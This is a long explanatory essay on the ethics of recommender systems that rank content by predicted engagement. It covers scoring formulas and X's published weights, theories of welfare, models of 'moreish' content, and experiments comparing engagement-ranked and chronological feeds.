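# The ethics of recommender systems that monitor users and maximise a utility

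## How does a recommender system decide what to show, and what about it can be judged?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a particular user from a stock too large to look through. Facebook, YouTube, TikTok, Netflix, Spotify, Amazon and Tinder all use them. The technique dates from the 1990s, when researchers wrote programs that predicted one person's taste from the ratings of people with similar taste, and online shops soon adopted it. Unlike a search engine, a recommender usually doesn't need a query. It works from a record of what the user has done before and puts first the items that score highest on some quantity the operator wants more of.

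Much of the ethical debate arises because users and operators can want different things from a recommender system. People open a feed to get news, find company or pass the time. The operator has usually set the system to increase engagement, which is measured by recorded behaviour such as clicks, viewing time, likes, comments and shares. Often the system serves both aims. When it doesn't, critics charge that it harms its users, manipulates them, changes what they want or harms people who have never used it. It is also unclear who should answer for the results, since no employee picked the items. Whether a charge holds depends a good deal on which part of the system it concerns.

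### The cycle and its decision rule

All these systems run some version of the same loop. The system records what the user does. It uses that record, and the records of people who behaved similarly, to estimate how the user would react to each available item. It shows the items with the best predicted reactions, logs whether the user clicks, watches, scrolls past or closes the app, and adjusts its estimates before choosing the next items.

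De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, treat the recommender and its user as a feedback system, in which each one's output is the other's input. As a result, the recommender's choices partly determine its evidence about what users like. Users can react only to what they have seen, so the lack of a click may mean that a user disliked an item or was never shown it. Items at the top of a list also get more attention than items lower down, whatever their merits.

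*An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* (Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman, 2018) describes a recommender as an intelligent software agent, a program that uses a model of its environment to take actions that further its goals, while gathering information to improve the model. In the cases the paper studies, the environment includes a human being, and the agent's reward depends on what that person does. "Agent" means only that the program makes decisions according to preferences and a representation of its surroundings, and whether it is also a moral agent is a separate dispute.

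Their idealised agent follows a rule from decision theory:

a* = argmax over a of Σₛ P(s | a, current state) × U(a, s)

Here *a* is an action open to the system, such as putting a particular video at the top of the screen. The current state is the situation before the system acts, and *s* is a state that might follow, such as "the user clicks" or "the user leaves". P(s | a, current state) is the probability of that outcome if the system takes action *a* now. U(a, s) measures how much the outcome counts towards the system's goal. Σ adds up the products of P and U over every possible outcome, which gives the action's expected utility. "Argmax" picks the action with the highest expected utility, and a* is that action.

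An advertising system can weigh the chance of a click against what the advertiser pays for it. Suppose one advertiser pays $2.00 per click and its advertisement has a 1% chance of being clicked, while another pays $0.50 and has a 5% chance. The expected revenues are 2 cents and 2.5 cents, so a system that maximises expected revenue shows the second advertisement.

Burr and colleagues say that real systems rarely work through every outcome like this, and that most rely on learned shortcuts that come close enough. According to De Pasquale and colleagues, the usual practice is to train a model on past interactions and show whatever it scores highest, while methods that plan over a longer run (reinforcement learning) remain largely experimental in production. So if a feed changes somebody over months, the change is more likely to be a by-product of many short-term choices than the result of a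 plan.

The rule is useful for ethics because it separates P, which the system learns from data, from U, which the designer chooses. An error in P is a mistake about the user, and more data may correct it. If U is badly chosen, more data won't fix it, and better predictions will only make the system better at maximising it.

### From the whole stock to one screen

Platforms guard the details, but in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) pieced together a common four-stage design from company blogs, papers by platform staff, journalism and leaked documents.

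1. Moderation. Automated filters remove items that break the law or the platform's policies, or flag them for a lower place later on.
2. Candidate selection. A quick, rough method cuts what may be millions of items to about 500. On some platforms these are mostly recent posts from accounts the user follows; on others a small model imitates the large one used in the next stage.
3. Ranking. The large model gives each candidate a score, and the system sorts them from highest to lowest.
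4. Re-ranking. The system adjusts the order so that the list works as a whole. Instagram, for example, has penalised successive posts by the same author in its Explore view.

The stages are less clearly separated in working code, where moderation happens at both the start and the end of the pipeline. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) followed one post through the code that X, formerly Twitter, released in 2025. The post was a reply by a subscriber with a paid blue checkmark, whom the viewer did not follow. It entered a pool of about 1,700 candidates. Filters checked that it was less than 48 hours old and that the viewer had not already seen it. A model then estimated the probability of 15 kinds of reaction, and the code combined these into a score. The default settings multiplied the score by 0.75 because the viewer did not follow the subscriber, and by 0.75 again because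 the post was a reply, which left 56% of the original. Optional filters could still remove the post at this point if X's language model, Grok, had labelled it as spam, gore, violence or adult content.

People chose those multipliers rather than predicting them. Somebody decided that a stranger's reply should compete at little more than half its score. Re-ranking involves similar decisions. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, JOPR's blog walk-through of the August 2026 release of X's code, an author's second post in a feed keeps 62.5% of its score and the third keeps 43.75%.

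### The scoring formula

The ranking score deserves a closer look, because most of the argument about "optimising for engagement" is about this one number. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, quotes a simplified sample from Thorburn and colleagues:

Value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

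Pr(like) is the estimated probability that the user will like this post if shown it, and dwell time is how long the user will spend looking at it. The first four terms forecast the user's behaviour, and Brown calls them the core of the ranking. The user's past behaviour has the biggest influence on these forecasts, ahead of age, location or network of friends. The three penalties estimate what kind of post it is. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from any particular platform.

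The formula is a special case of the decision rule. If U assigns one point to a like, three to a comment and so on, and the points add up, then the expected utility of showing a post is this weighted sum. The probabilities correspond to P and the weights to U.

In an invented example with two posts, all the penalty terms are zero. Post A is an argument that people reply to and share. Post B is a pleasant clip that people like and watch for slightly longer.

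| Reaction (weight) | A: prediction | A: points | B: prediction | B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like (1) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Comment (3) | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Share (10) | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Dwell time (4) | 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.6 | 2.40 |
| Total | | 2.90 | | 2.86 |

Post A goes first. If the operator halves the weight on shares, from 10 to 5, A's score falls to 2.65 and B's to 2.81, so B now goes first. The posts, the user and the accuracy of the predictions are the same as before, but the operator has decided that sharing matters less. Making that change to every feed on a large platform alters what a great many people read and whose work reaches them, so the choice of weights has moral consequences, even if the engineer who makes it thinks of it as tuning.

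Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, draw the same distinction in X's code between estimating reactions, which is a forecasting task, and setting what each reaction is worth, which is a judgment made by the platform. In the 2023 version, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. According to PPC Land, X published a new version in January 2026 that used a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models. The transformer now predicted the reactions, but X still combined the predictions in a weighted sum. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reports that the company added its working weights to the public code on 13 August 2026. The weight of a reply had dropped to 5.0, and copying a post's link counted 40 times as much as a like.

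These values change over time. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one person's reading of the later releases, reports that the penalty for a predicted "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −53.07 in early November and then to −55.72, and that the weight for a like is now 0.708. Burr and colleagues say that the designer selects the utility function and keeps it fixed, but this is true only between revisions. Some companies also let software tune the weights to serve a single higher measure, such as how many users come back, though people still choose that measure.

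Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that this viewer will react in a certain way, not a count of past reactions. A report has a weight of −234 in X's August code, and JOPR explains why the claim that one report cancels 468 likes is wrong. Reports are very rare, so they need a large weight to affect the score at all. With a 5% chance of a like and a 0.01% chance of a report, the two terms are +0.025 and −0.023, and roughly cancel. Part of each weight therefore adjusts for how likely the reaction is, so an outsider who wants to know what a platform values needs the typical probabilities as well.

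Designers also choose how the formula combines its terms. If it adds them up, enough predicted likes can always make up for a lack of predicted replies. Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 ranking in a simulation calibrated on posts about the 2024 US election. Changing the weights did little to narrow the advantage of low-credibility sources, or even widened it. Requiring a minimum of predicted replies and quotes before a post could get its full score did narrow it. The simulation wasn't a trial on real users, but it suggests that a critic who looks only at the weights may miss the more important choice of how to combine the terms.

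Most social media companies keep the designs of their recommender systems confidential, so outsiders often cannot examine them. In the 2025 release from X that Bekavac and Mayer audited, all 30 ranking weights were set to a default of 0.0, and the real values were held elsewhere. Outsiders could see which reactions X predicted but not which ones it rewarded. X has since published its weights.

### Two words that mislead

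The word "utility" can mislead. In everyday English, and in much moral philosophy, it suggests something good for somebody. Burr and colleagues use it in the decision theorist's sense, as a number that represents what an agent's choices aim at, and they say explicitly that this commits them to no ethical theory. A system that maximises utility in this sense may be maximising clicks, so the safest word for the quantity in the formula is "objective". Welfare is different, because it means how well a person's life goes for that person. Whether engagement is a decent measure of welfare is an empirical and philosophical question that the formula cannot settle. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) avoids the confusion by using "usefulness" for a benefit to people.

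The other is "feedback". Engineers use "relevance feedback" for a signal that the system treats as showing that the user wanted an item. Users sometimes give it deliberately, by rating a film or pressing a button that says "show fewer posts like this". Far more often the system infers it from behaviour, because watching people takes less effort than asking them and doesn't interrupt them. The system counts a click, a pause in scrolling and a video watched to the end as signs of approval.

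Likes, comments and shares fall in a grey area between explicit and inferred signals. Thorburn and colleagues class them as explicit, which they are in the sense that the user means to press the button. But someone who likes a cousin's wedding photo is communicating with the cousin. Burr and colleagues point out that users may not realise that such acts also serve as evidence of relevance. They add that any inferred signal can show that an item was rewarding enough to click, but not why.

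### The late-night viewer

An invented case shows where that limit matters. A woman who lives alone scrolls through short videos in bed, usually at about one in the morning. She has never searched for anything about loneliness, and she never likes, shares or comments on videos about it, but she spends longer on them than on other videos.

On the first night, the system predicts a like probability of 0.02, a comment probability of 0.01, no shares and a dwell time of 0.5 for one such video. With the sample weights, the video scores 2.05, well behind posts A and B. After she lingers on such videos for a week, the dwell estimate has risen to 0.9 and the score to 3.65, and videos about loneliness fill the top of her feed. Nobody at the company intervened, and the weights stayed the same. The score rose only because the dwell prediction became more accurate.

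The log would look the same whether the videos comfort her, keep her awake and make her feel worse, or hold her attention at one in the morning and leave her regretting at breakfast that she watched them.

Someone who objects to this could be judging either the single recommendation or the objective behind it. Judging the recommendation means asking whether to show this video to this person at this hour. The facts about her matter most here, and the verdict may well differ between the first video and the fortieth. The objective applies to every user. Giving four points to each unit of dwell time treats lingering as a good thing to produce, whether she is lingering over videos or someone else is lingering over a recipe. The two judgements can differ because a sound objective will still yield some bad recommendations when predictions fail, and a poor one will yield plenty that people are glad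 of.

The third thing to judge is the company's decision to deploy the system. The company chose to run this objective on people it knows only through their behaviour, and it may or may not have tested the system first or given them an easy way to ask for something else. Judging that decision means asking what the company knew and what else it could have done. The second question is harder than critics sometimes acknowledge. Stray and colleagues observe that telling a platform to stop optimising for engagement leaves open what it should optimise instead, since most of this technology needs some measurable target. They also list the parties with a stake in the answer: users, the people who make the content, the platform, and people who use none of it.

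### A map of the ethical problems

*Recommender systems and their ethical challenges* (Milano, Taddeo and Floridi, 2020) surveys the scattered literature and finds six areas of concern: inappropriate content, privacy, autonomy and personal identity, opacity, fairness, and social effects such as the narrowing of public debate. It classifies them by whether a system reduces somebody's utility or violates somebody's rights, and whether it does so immediately or by exposing people to a risk. "Utility" here means the interests of everyone with a stake in the system, so it is much closer to welfare than to the U in the decision rule.

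| | Immediate harm | Exposure to risk |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of utility | Inappropriate content | Opacity |
| Violation of rights | Unfair recommendations; encroachment on autonomy and identity | Privacy; social effects |

People may resist the claim, in the column on risk, that exposing someone to danger can wrong them even if nothing bad follows. Milano and colleagues defend it by comparison with medicine, where a doctor who treats a patient negligently has wronged that patient even if the patient recovers. By the same reasoning, a company that shows videos about loneliness to thousands of people at night, without checking how this affects the vulnerable among them, may have wronged the late-night viewer even if she turns out to be fine.

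Her case also shows that the boxes overlap. If the videos lower her mood, she loses utility at once. If the stored record of her nights reveals that she is lonely and then leaks, the leak violates her privacy. If she wants to stop and the feed makes stopping harder, it interferes with her autonomy. Milano and colleagues don't keep the boxes strictly separate either. The table puts social effects under rights, but their text describes the same effects as damage to "social utility" and gives the spread of anti-vaccine propaganda as an example. The scheme is more useful as a checklist than for deciding which wrong is most serious.

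They also found that most of the literature considers only the person who receives the recommendations and neglects providers and society at large. They deliberately set intentions aside, arguing that a system's behaviour and impact are enough to show what is at stake. That seems right for the single recommendation and the objective, since software has no intentions in the ordinary sense, but it is more doubtful for the decision to deploy. Two companies could run identical code with identical results, but if one had read its own research on what the feed does to people like the late-night viewer and the other had never looked into it, most people would judge the two companies differently.

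## Do clicks and viewing time show what is good for the user?

A company that ranks posts by predicted engagement has a ready defence of its objective. Nobody forces the late-night viewer to watch. If she keeps watching, she presumably wants to, and giving people what they want is usually a way of doing them good. The argument has three steps:

1. What people choose shows what they prefer. Economists call this assumption revealed preference, and it goes back to Paul Samuelson's work in 1938.
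2. People are better off when they get what they prefer.
3. So a system that predicts people's choices accurately, and shows them what they are likely to choose, makes them better off.

Companies seldom state the assumption that clicks and viewing time show what is good for the user. Sgarro and Ramachandran (2025), in *It's Time to Rethink the Assumptions*, find this assumption in YouTube's use of viewing time. It equates the time a user spends watching with the time she wants to spend, and the time she wants to spend with what is best for her. They call this logic convenient because it makes whatever is best for the user also best for business.

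Researchers make the same assumption when they test their systems. According to *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), the dominant measures treat behaviour as the truth about whether users are satisfied. In *We’re Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (2025), the recommender-systems researchers Said, Pera and Ekstrand complained that popular methods still assume a small set of clicks reveals a person's true order of preference. A typical test checks whether a model can find the items that users found in the past, so the model gets no credit for recommending a better item that a user never saw.

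Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, attack the argument as a whole. Researchers usually describe recommenders as estimating users' preferences in order to recommend good items. Khosrowi and Beck point out that this is a consequentialist moral justification, because it rests on how well off the system leaves people, measured by how far their preferences are satisfied. They call the justification "severely undertheorized and defective". In their view, researchers in the field have no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related, so they can't say which preferences matter for welfare, and they rely on old economic theories that decades of behavioural science and philosophy have contradicted.

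Khosrowi and Beck raise several connected challenges to the idea that recommenders use genuine information about the preferences that matter. One theme of their paper is that predictions can be self-fulfilling. The late-night viewer may watch videos about loneliness only because they fill her feed, and the log will then seem to confirm that she wanted them. As a remedy, they sketch a research programme across several disciplines to give recommenders a coherent basis in the theory of welfare.

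A practice can do good even if nobody can explain how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, but they could check whether a patient's fever went down. A company that records only engagement has no similar way to check whether its recommendations are good for users.

### Which preferences do choices reveal?

Beck explains in *The Econ within or the Econ above* that traditional welfare economics treats preferences as relevant to welfare only if they have four properties. They must be complete, so that the person can compare any two options, and transitive, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. They must also be stable over time and independent of context.

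At one in the morning, the late-night viewer picks another video over sleep, though at breakfast she would have picked sleep. If her preference depends on the hour, the operator can't tell from the log which preference to serve. Burr and colleagues raise a more difficult possibility, that she has no settled preference, and cite psychological research suggesting that people often construct their preferences when a choice comes up.

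This is a problem for step 1 in particular. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, a paper on how to make AI systems act as people want, identifies the same step in its own field. It describes a broadly "preferentist" approach, one thesis of which is that human behaviour is well modelled as roughly maximising the satisfaction of preferences. That model may not fit how most people spend their evenings.

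### The BBC's readers and the tabloids

In *What Makes Us Click?* (2012), Hensinger, Flaounas and Cristianini collected stories that the BBC had put on its main page during 2010, some of which had also made its list of most-clicked stories. They paired each popular story with one from the same day that hadn't made the list, and trained a model to tell them apart using only the headline and short description. The model learned a weight for each word, so it could be used to score the appeal of any story from any outlet.

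They then used a scale built from BBC readers' clicks to score a year of main-page stories from 33 British and American outlets. Three tabloids, the Daily Mirror, the Daily Mail and the Sun, came first, second and third, and the BBC came 25th.

Burr and colleagues, who include one of the experimenters, ask why those readers don't just read the tabloids. They suggest that people may not seek out tabloid-style stories but can't resist them when they see them. If so, a system trained on clicks learns what people can't resist rather than what they want. They interpret data from two screen-time projects, Time Well Spent and Moment, in the same way. The people in that data used Facebook for an average of 59 minutes a day, and 64% regretted their use of it.

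The headline study doesn't quite show this. The Daily Telegraph came fourth and the Guardian seventh, and neither is a tabloid. When the model scored the BBC's stories by topic, politics scored above entertainment. That may be peculiar to the BBC. *The Appeal of Politics on Online Readers*, a related study by Hensinger, Flaounas and Cristianini, found that public-affairs content made articles less appealing to 12 of 14 audiences. The headline study's models were also fairly weak. Those for its six outlets usually picked the more popular story in over 60% of pairs, where guessing would get 50%.

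Hensinger and colleagues warn that they measured what makes people click on an article, and that choosing an outlet is a different decision. This also suggests a simpler answer to the puzzle, which is that choosing the BBC is behaviour too. A reader who goes to the BBC's site and then clicks on its most lurid headline has made two choices that suggest different preferences. A recommender trained only on clicks learns from the second choice and not the first. So one can accept that behaviour reveals something about preferences and still object that operators are selective about which behaviour they use.

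### How a longer session can be worth less

A feed can hold a user's attention for longer and still be worth less to her. Suppose one feed holds her for 60 minutes. Compared with what she would otherwise be doing, 20 of those minutes are worth +1 each to her and the other 40 are worth −0.4 each, so the hour is worth 20 − 16 = 4. Another feed holds her for 25 minutes worth 0.8 each, a total of 20. Ranking by engagement would put the first feed ahead, even though it adds only a fifth as much to her welfare as the second.

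If the good minutes came first and she had stopped after them, the longer feed would also have been worth 20. The videos she came for were fine, and she lost most of the benefit by continuing to watch.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show that clicks and viewing time can mislead even a platform that cares only about its users' happiness. They compare the platform to a well-meaning party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it. The guest may be delighted, or may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the host could have refilled it without this worry.

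Their model splits the user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts to the item on the screen. System 2 looks ahead and decides whether to open the app at all. Four quantities determine what happens:

- *v* is the average value of an item to system 2, for as long as it still wants more.
- *W* is what system 2 could have gained in the same time away from the platform.
- *q*, the "span", is the probability after each item that system 2 still wants more.
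- *p*, the "moreishness", is the probability that an item hooks system 1, so that the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to stop.

A session has two phases. While system 2 still wants more, each item brings a net gain of v − W, and this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that the user has had enough, but she can only leave when an item fails to hook system 1. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs her W, the value of what she could have been doing. Adding the phases gives the expected length of the session, T, and its expected net value to her, S:

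T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If S would be negative, system 2 never opens the app, and both numbers are zero. The platform can observe T but not S.

Take v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, and let the platform try out increasingly moreish content:

| Moreishness (p) | Items watched (T) | Net value to the user (S) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
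| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

Engagement climbs steadily and then collapses, because by p = 0.92 a visit is worse for the user than no visit. The user then stops visiting, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". They prove that when the platform can vary only moreishness, the level that maximises engagement leaves the user with a net value of exactly zero. In this example, that level is about p = 0.91, which gives a session of 15 items.

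A session can also reach 15 items because the user wants to watch them. If p stays at 0 and q rises to about 0.93, she again watches 15 items on average, but now she wants all of them and the visit is worth 30. The platform can't tell this visit from one worth nothing by the length of the session alone. A well-meaning outsider with no profit motive would have the same problem. Kleinberg and colleagues mention a browser plug-in that re-ranks the feed according to the user's activity. Without further information, it would also rank highest whatever held her attention longest.

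They don't conclude that engagement is always a bad guide. If the content that maximises engagement differs from the content that is best for the user, they prove that one of two things must be true. Either it is more moreish, or it has a longer span and a lower value per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. When neither problem can be large, engagement works quite well. Suppose no content has a moreishness above α, and the average value of every kind of content lies within β of some typical value v₀. Then maximising engagement costs the user at most

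2β × T* + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

where T* is the length of a session with the content that is best for her. With α = 0.05, β = 0.1, v₀ = 3 and T* = 5, the loss is at most about 1.2, out of a possible value of about 10. Nor is moreishness always bad. If the more moreish videos are also more enjoyable, the best feed for the user may contain a fair amount of them.

Whether viewing time is a decent proxy for what is good for the user depends on the platform's content, which the platform can investigate. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how they feel after a session. If satisfaction rises with the length of the session and then starts to fall, the content is probably valuable but also moreish. Another sign of moreish content is that sessions get longer while fewer people visit. If many users leave as soon as a break reminder appears, they had probably stayed on impulse.

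All this is theory, and the paper includes no measurements of p or q for a real feed. The model assumes that users know roughly what a visit is worth to them and stay away if it isn't worth it, which doesn't seem to describe someone who deletes an app and reinstalls it two days later. It also assumes that no amount of watching changes the user.

Kleinberg and colleagues' biggest assumption is the moral one that system 2's preferences are the user's actual preferences, and that system 1's are an obstacle to them. That seems right when a user is watching her fortieth video at two in the morning. But system 2 can also be too high-minded, as when she resolves to watch lectures and forgets how much she needed to laugh. Favouring system 2 therefore requires a further argument, perhaps one based on second-order desires, and the model doesn't contain one.

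### Is getting what you prefer the same as being well off?

Suppose the operator could identify exactly what the late-night viewer prefers. Philosophers would still disagree about Step 2, the claim that satisfying this preference makes her better off. Their theories of welfare differ on what is good for her at one in the morning.

| Theory | What makes a life go well | A good recommendation for the late-night viewer |
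|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Pleasure and freedom from suffering | Whatever leaves her feeling best overall, including the next day |
| Actual preferences | Getting what she in fact wants | Another video, if she wants it more than sleep |
| Informed preferences | Getting what she would want if she knew the facts and thought clearly | What she would pick if she knew how breakfast would feel |
| Objective list | Goods such as friendship, knowledge and health, whether or not she wants them | Something that leads to company, or lets her sleep |
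| Capabilities | Real freedom to do and be what she has reason to value | A selection that leaves her real alternatives, including stopping |

The case for treating engagement as a measure of what is good for the user depends on the actual-preference theory, but even that theory doesn't straightforwardly support it. A user who wants the next video may also want to be rested for work and to have more friends. The theory has to count those preferences too, even though they don't produce clicks.

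Preferences can also rest on mistakes. Sgarro and Ramachandran give the example of a user whose feed leads him to believe false claims about medicine, which then damage his health, even though he got what he chose at every step. The informed-preference theory handles this case well, because he wouldn't have chosen those posts had he known that they were false. But the theory is hard to apply in practice, because it depends on what he would choose in circumstances he has never been in, and we can't learn that from a log of what he did choose.

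A hedonist would worry less about social media than most of its critics do. If the videos soothe the viewer and she wakes up feeling no worse, a hedonist would call even the fortieth video a good recommendation, however aimless her evening looks to others. Many companies try to find out how people feel by asking them. Sgarro and Ramachandran object that the answers depend partly on temperament and on what people have got used to. Someone with poor eyesight or a bad internet connection may report the same satisfaction as someone with neither, because she is cheerful or has adapted.

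Objective-list theories avoid that difficulty because friendship is on the list whether or not she still misses it. But someone has to decide what goes on the list, and a company that filled her feed with material meant to improve her, against her wishes, could fairly be accused of paternalism. Accepting such a theory doesn't mean supporting this, since a person can believe that friendship is good for everybody and still doubt that a video app should arrange it.

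Sgarro and Ramachandran favour the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach, which focuses on what people are really able to do and be, not only on what they actually do. They apply it to a man scrolling through X. They call his endless scrolling an "unfreedom" because personalisation keeps narrowing his feed towards what he has already chosen, and he can't easily take his contacts to another platform. They also want people to examine and debate which capabilities matter in online spaces, instead of accepting anyone's preferences as given.

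*From Engagement to Empowerment*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes the same approach as a common framework for work on fairness, diversity and transparency, since recommenders now influence access to jobs and education. The approach looks most convincing in those areas. A woman who never sees a vacancy can't apply for it, however satisfied she is with her feed. The loss is less clear with entertainment, because the late-night viewer can close the app with one tap. Critics and defenders of these feeds disagree about whether she is really free to do so at that hour, which is a question about autonomy.

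A defender of engagement could weaken step 2 to say that satisfying preferences is good evidence of welfare, even if welfare doesn't consist in it, since adults generally know their own interests better than a company does. This version is much more plausible, though more so for some choices than others. Someone who compares three films and rents one is using what she knows about herself, while someone who pauses over a video as she scrolls is hardly doing so. A system that relies on dwell time treats both as decisions.

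### Who gains when predictions improve?

Step 3 moves from accurate prediction to benefit for users in general. *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (Haupt, 2025) studies a system that measures preferences with some error, in a population with a majority taste and a minority taste. If the errors are equally likely in both directions, recommendations become more concentrated than they would be with full information, and consumer welfare becomes more unequal. Other patterns of error can increase or decrease concentration.

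A recommender system can neglect a minority of users even though nobody designed it to, and its average result can still look good. Suppose that 80 users out of 100 like A and 20 like B, and that the system identifies each user's preference correctly 70% of the time. It will label 38 people as fans of B, but only 14 of them are, and the other 24 are fans of A. Even a user labelled as a fan of B is therefore more likely to prefer A. A system designed to satisfy as many people as possible will show A to all 100, so no fan of B gets a suitable recommendation. Showing B to anyone would increase the number of satisfied users only if the system identified preferences correctly more than 80% of the time.

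Better information about users' preferences helps them when the algorithm's objective is their own. In an experiment for *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, Schleef (2026) elicited people's preferences and then had them make choices with help from personalised recommendation algorithms. People chose options with a higher expected value when the algorithm optimised for their utility alone. But Schleef had elicited the preferences separately and chose that objective, which a company does not do when it infers preferences from engagement and then maximises engagement.

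### In defence of behavioural data

Behaviour is still some evidence of what is good for the user. Someone who skips every cookery video for a year is better off if the system stops showing them. Kleinberg and colleagues also note that surveys produce orders of magnitude less data than behaviour does. They recommend using surveys to find out when engagement can be trusted, rather than replacing engagement data with them.

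Asking people what they want also has problems. Someone may ask for uplifting documentaries and then watch reality shows about crime. She may lack willpower, or she may have been describing the person she would like to be. Few users rate anything, and Sgarro and Ramachandran doubt that constant requests for feedback make those who do reflect much. If a streaming service followed its customers' stated wishes and more of them cancelled, it would be strange to insist that they were now getting what they really wanted. In an article quoted in *Preferences in Recommender Systems* (2023), Thorburn, Stray and Bengani propose asking people as well as watching them, and using models that separate motives, behaviour and outcomes. The late-night viewer might start watching out of loneliness, linger, and regret it afterwards, but at present the system records only the lingering.

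A Netflix engineer has argued that people would certainly rather have the recommendations of Netflix or YouTube than a random selection, so in that basic sense the systems already serve their users. This is surely true for most people. A random selection from millions of videos would be very bad, which critics who treat feeds as purely harmful tend to forget. Some people are exceptions, such as those who try to switch off YouTube's recommendations because they watch more than they want to. Netflix also has a better claim than most to be serving its users, because it earns much of its money from subscriptions, and people decide more calmly whether to keep paying than whether to watch another episode.

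Still, doing better than a random selection is very weak evidence that a recommender is good for its users, and so is the fact that people keep coming back. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a user returns as long as a visit is worth slightly more to her than staying away. She would still come back if the platform in the table raised moreishness from 0 to 0.9, nearly tripled the length of her sessions and removed nine-tenths of each visit's value to her.

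## Are people better or worse off with feeds ranked for engagement?

Kleinberg and colleagues show that a feed could keep people using it for longer while doing them less good. Finding out whether real feeds do this takes experiments that compare the feed with something else. Suppose the late-night viewer deletes her app and feels better a month later. The cause may be the loss of the ranking, which filled her feed with videos about loneliness. It may also be the loss of autoplay, which started the next video before she had decided to watch it, or of something any social network would have, such as photographs of parties she wasn't at.

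To isolate the effect of ranking, researchers would have to keep users on the app and change only which posts they see and in what order. To isolate the effect of autoplay, they would have to switch it off and leave the ranking unchanged. Most of the large experiments on welfare instead pay people to leave a platform, which is much easier than changing what a company's software shows, so they measure the effect of the platform as a whole.

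### What Twitter's ranking changed

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compares Twitter's engagement ranking with a chronological feed. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension covered each person's screen while it collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking had chosen for them. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then read the two sets shuffled together and answered questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it when they used Twitter.

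The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers are spread. If answers follow a bell curve, a rise of 0.1 standard deviations moves someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th, and a rise of 0.5 moves them to about the 69th.

| Outcome | Engagement feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the tweet's author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or own side | +0.24 |
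| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Anxiety the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Sadness the reader felt | +0.09 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Reader wants such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

Readers felt more of all four emotions with the engagement feed. Milli and colleagues had predicted that it would leave them happier and less angry, because companies keep the rankings that bring people back. Readers also liked the engagement feed slightly better overall, so the result doesn't support the view that ranking for engagement gives people nothing they want.

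Politics was different, because people told the researchers that they wanted the political tweets picked by the ranking less than the ones they would have seen in date order. This weakens the defence that an angry feed gives people what they want because they sometimes want to be angry, for instance about a corrupt minister. Twitter's own tests had found that engagement ranking makes people spend longer on the platform, so someone who judged the ranking by time spent would have called it a clear success and missed that its political choices were unwelcome.

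The researchers also built a third feed for each person by taking the roughly twenty tweets the person had already judged and putting the ones they wanted first. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, and it made readers happier. However, these differences came almost entirely from dropping tweets from the reader's political opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement feed. Only about twenty tweets were available, half of them picked for engagement, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents to replace the dropped ones.

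These are reactions to single tweets, so they don't show whether people are worse off over a longer period. The participants came from a crowd-working site and were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey. They had to read every tweet, whereas ordinary users scroll past most. The algorithm also influenced the chronological feed, because people find some of the accounts they follow through recommendations, and writers learn what the ranking rewards. The measured differences could therefore be too small. X has since rewritten its ranking, so the results apply to the system of early 2023.

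We would learn more about welfare from an experiment that changes the ranking for months. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) did this with 9,386 people over six months and found no effect on well-being. But the alternatives it tested were aimed mainly at reducing political hostility, and it could alter feeds only in a desktop browser, so the result is weak evidence about how feeds affect people who watch videos on their phones.

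### Rabbit holes

Critics also say that feeds lead people step by step towards more extreme or more distressing material. The late-night viewer, for instance, might go from videos about loneliness to videos about despair within weeks.

The best-known version of the charge concerned politics on YouTube. Milli and colleagues recount that researchers often hypothesised that its recommendations led users down "rabbit holes" to politically extreme content. Later studies found that users often reached extreme channels through subscriptions or links from other sites. One of them, published in 2023 by Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and others, also found that these viewers were already resentful. So people's existing demand for extreme content may explain some of the viewing that had seemed to result from YouTube's recommendations.

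This weakens the claim that recommendations are the main route to extremism, but they may still contribute. A user may subscribe after watching a recommended video, in which case counting later visits as the user's own choice understates the algorithm's influence.

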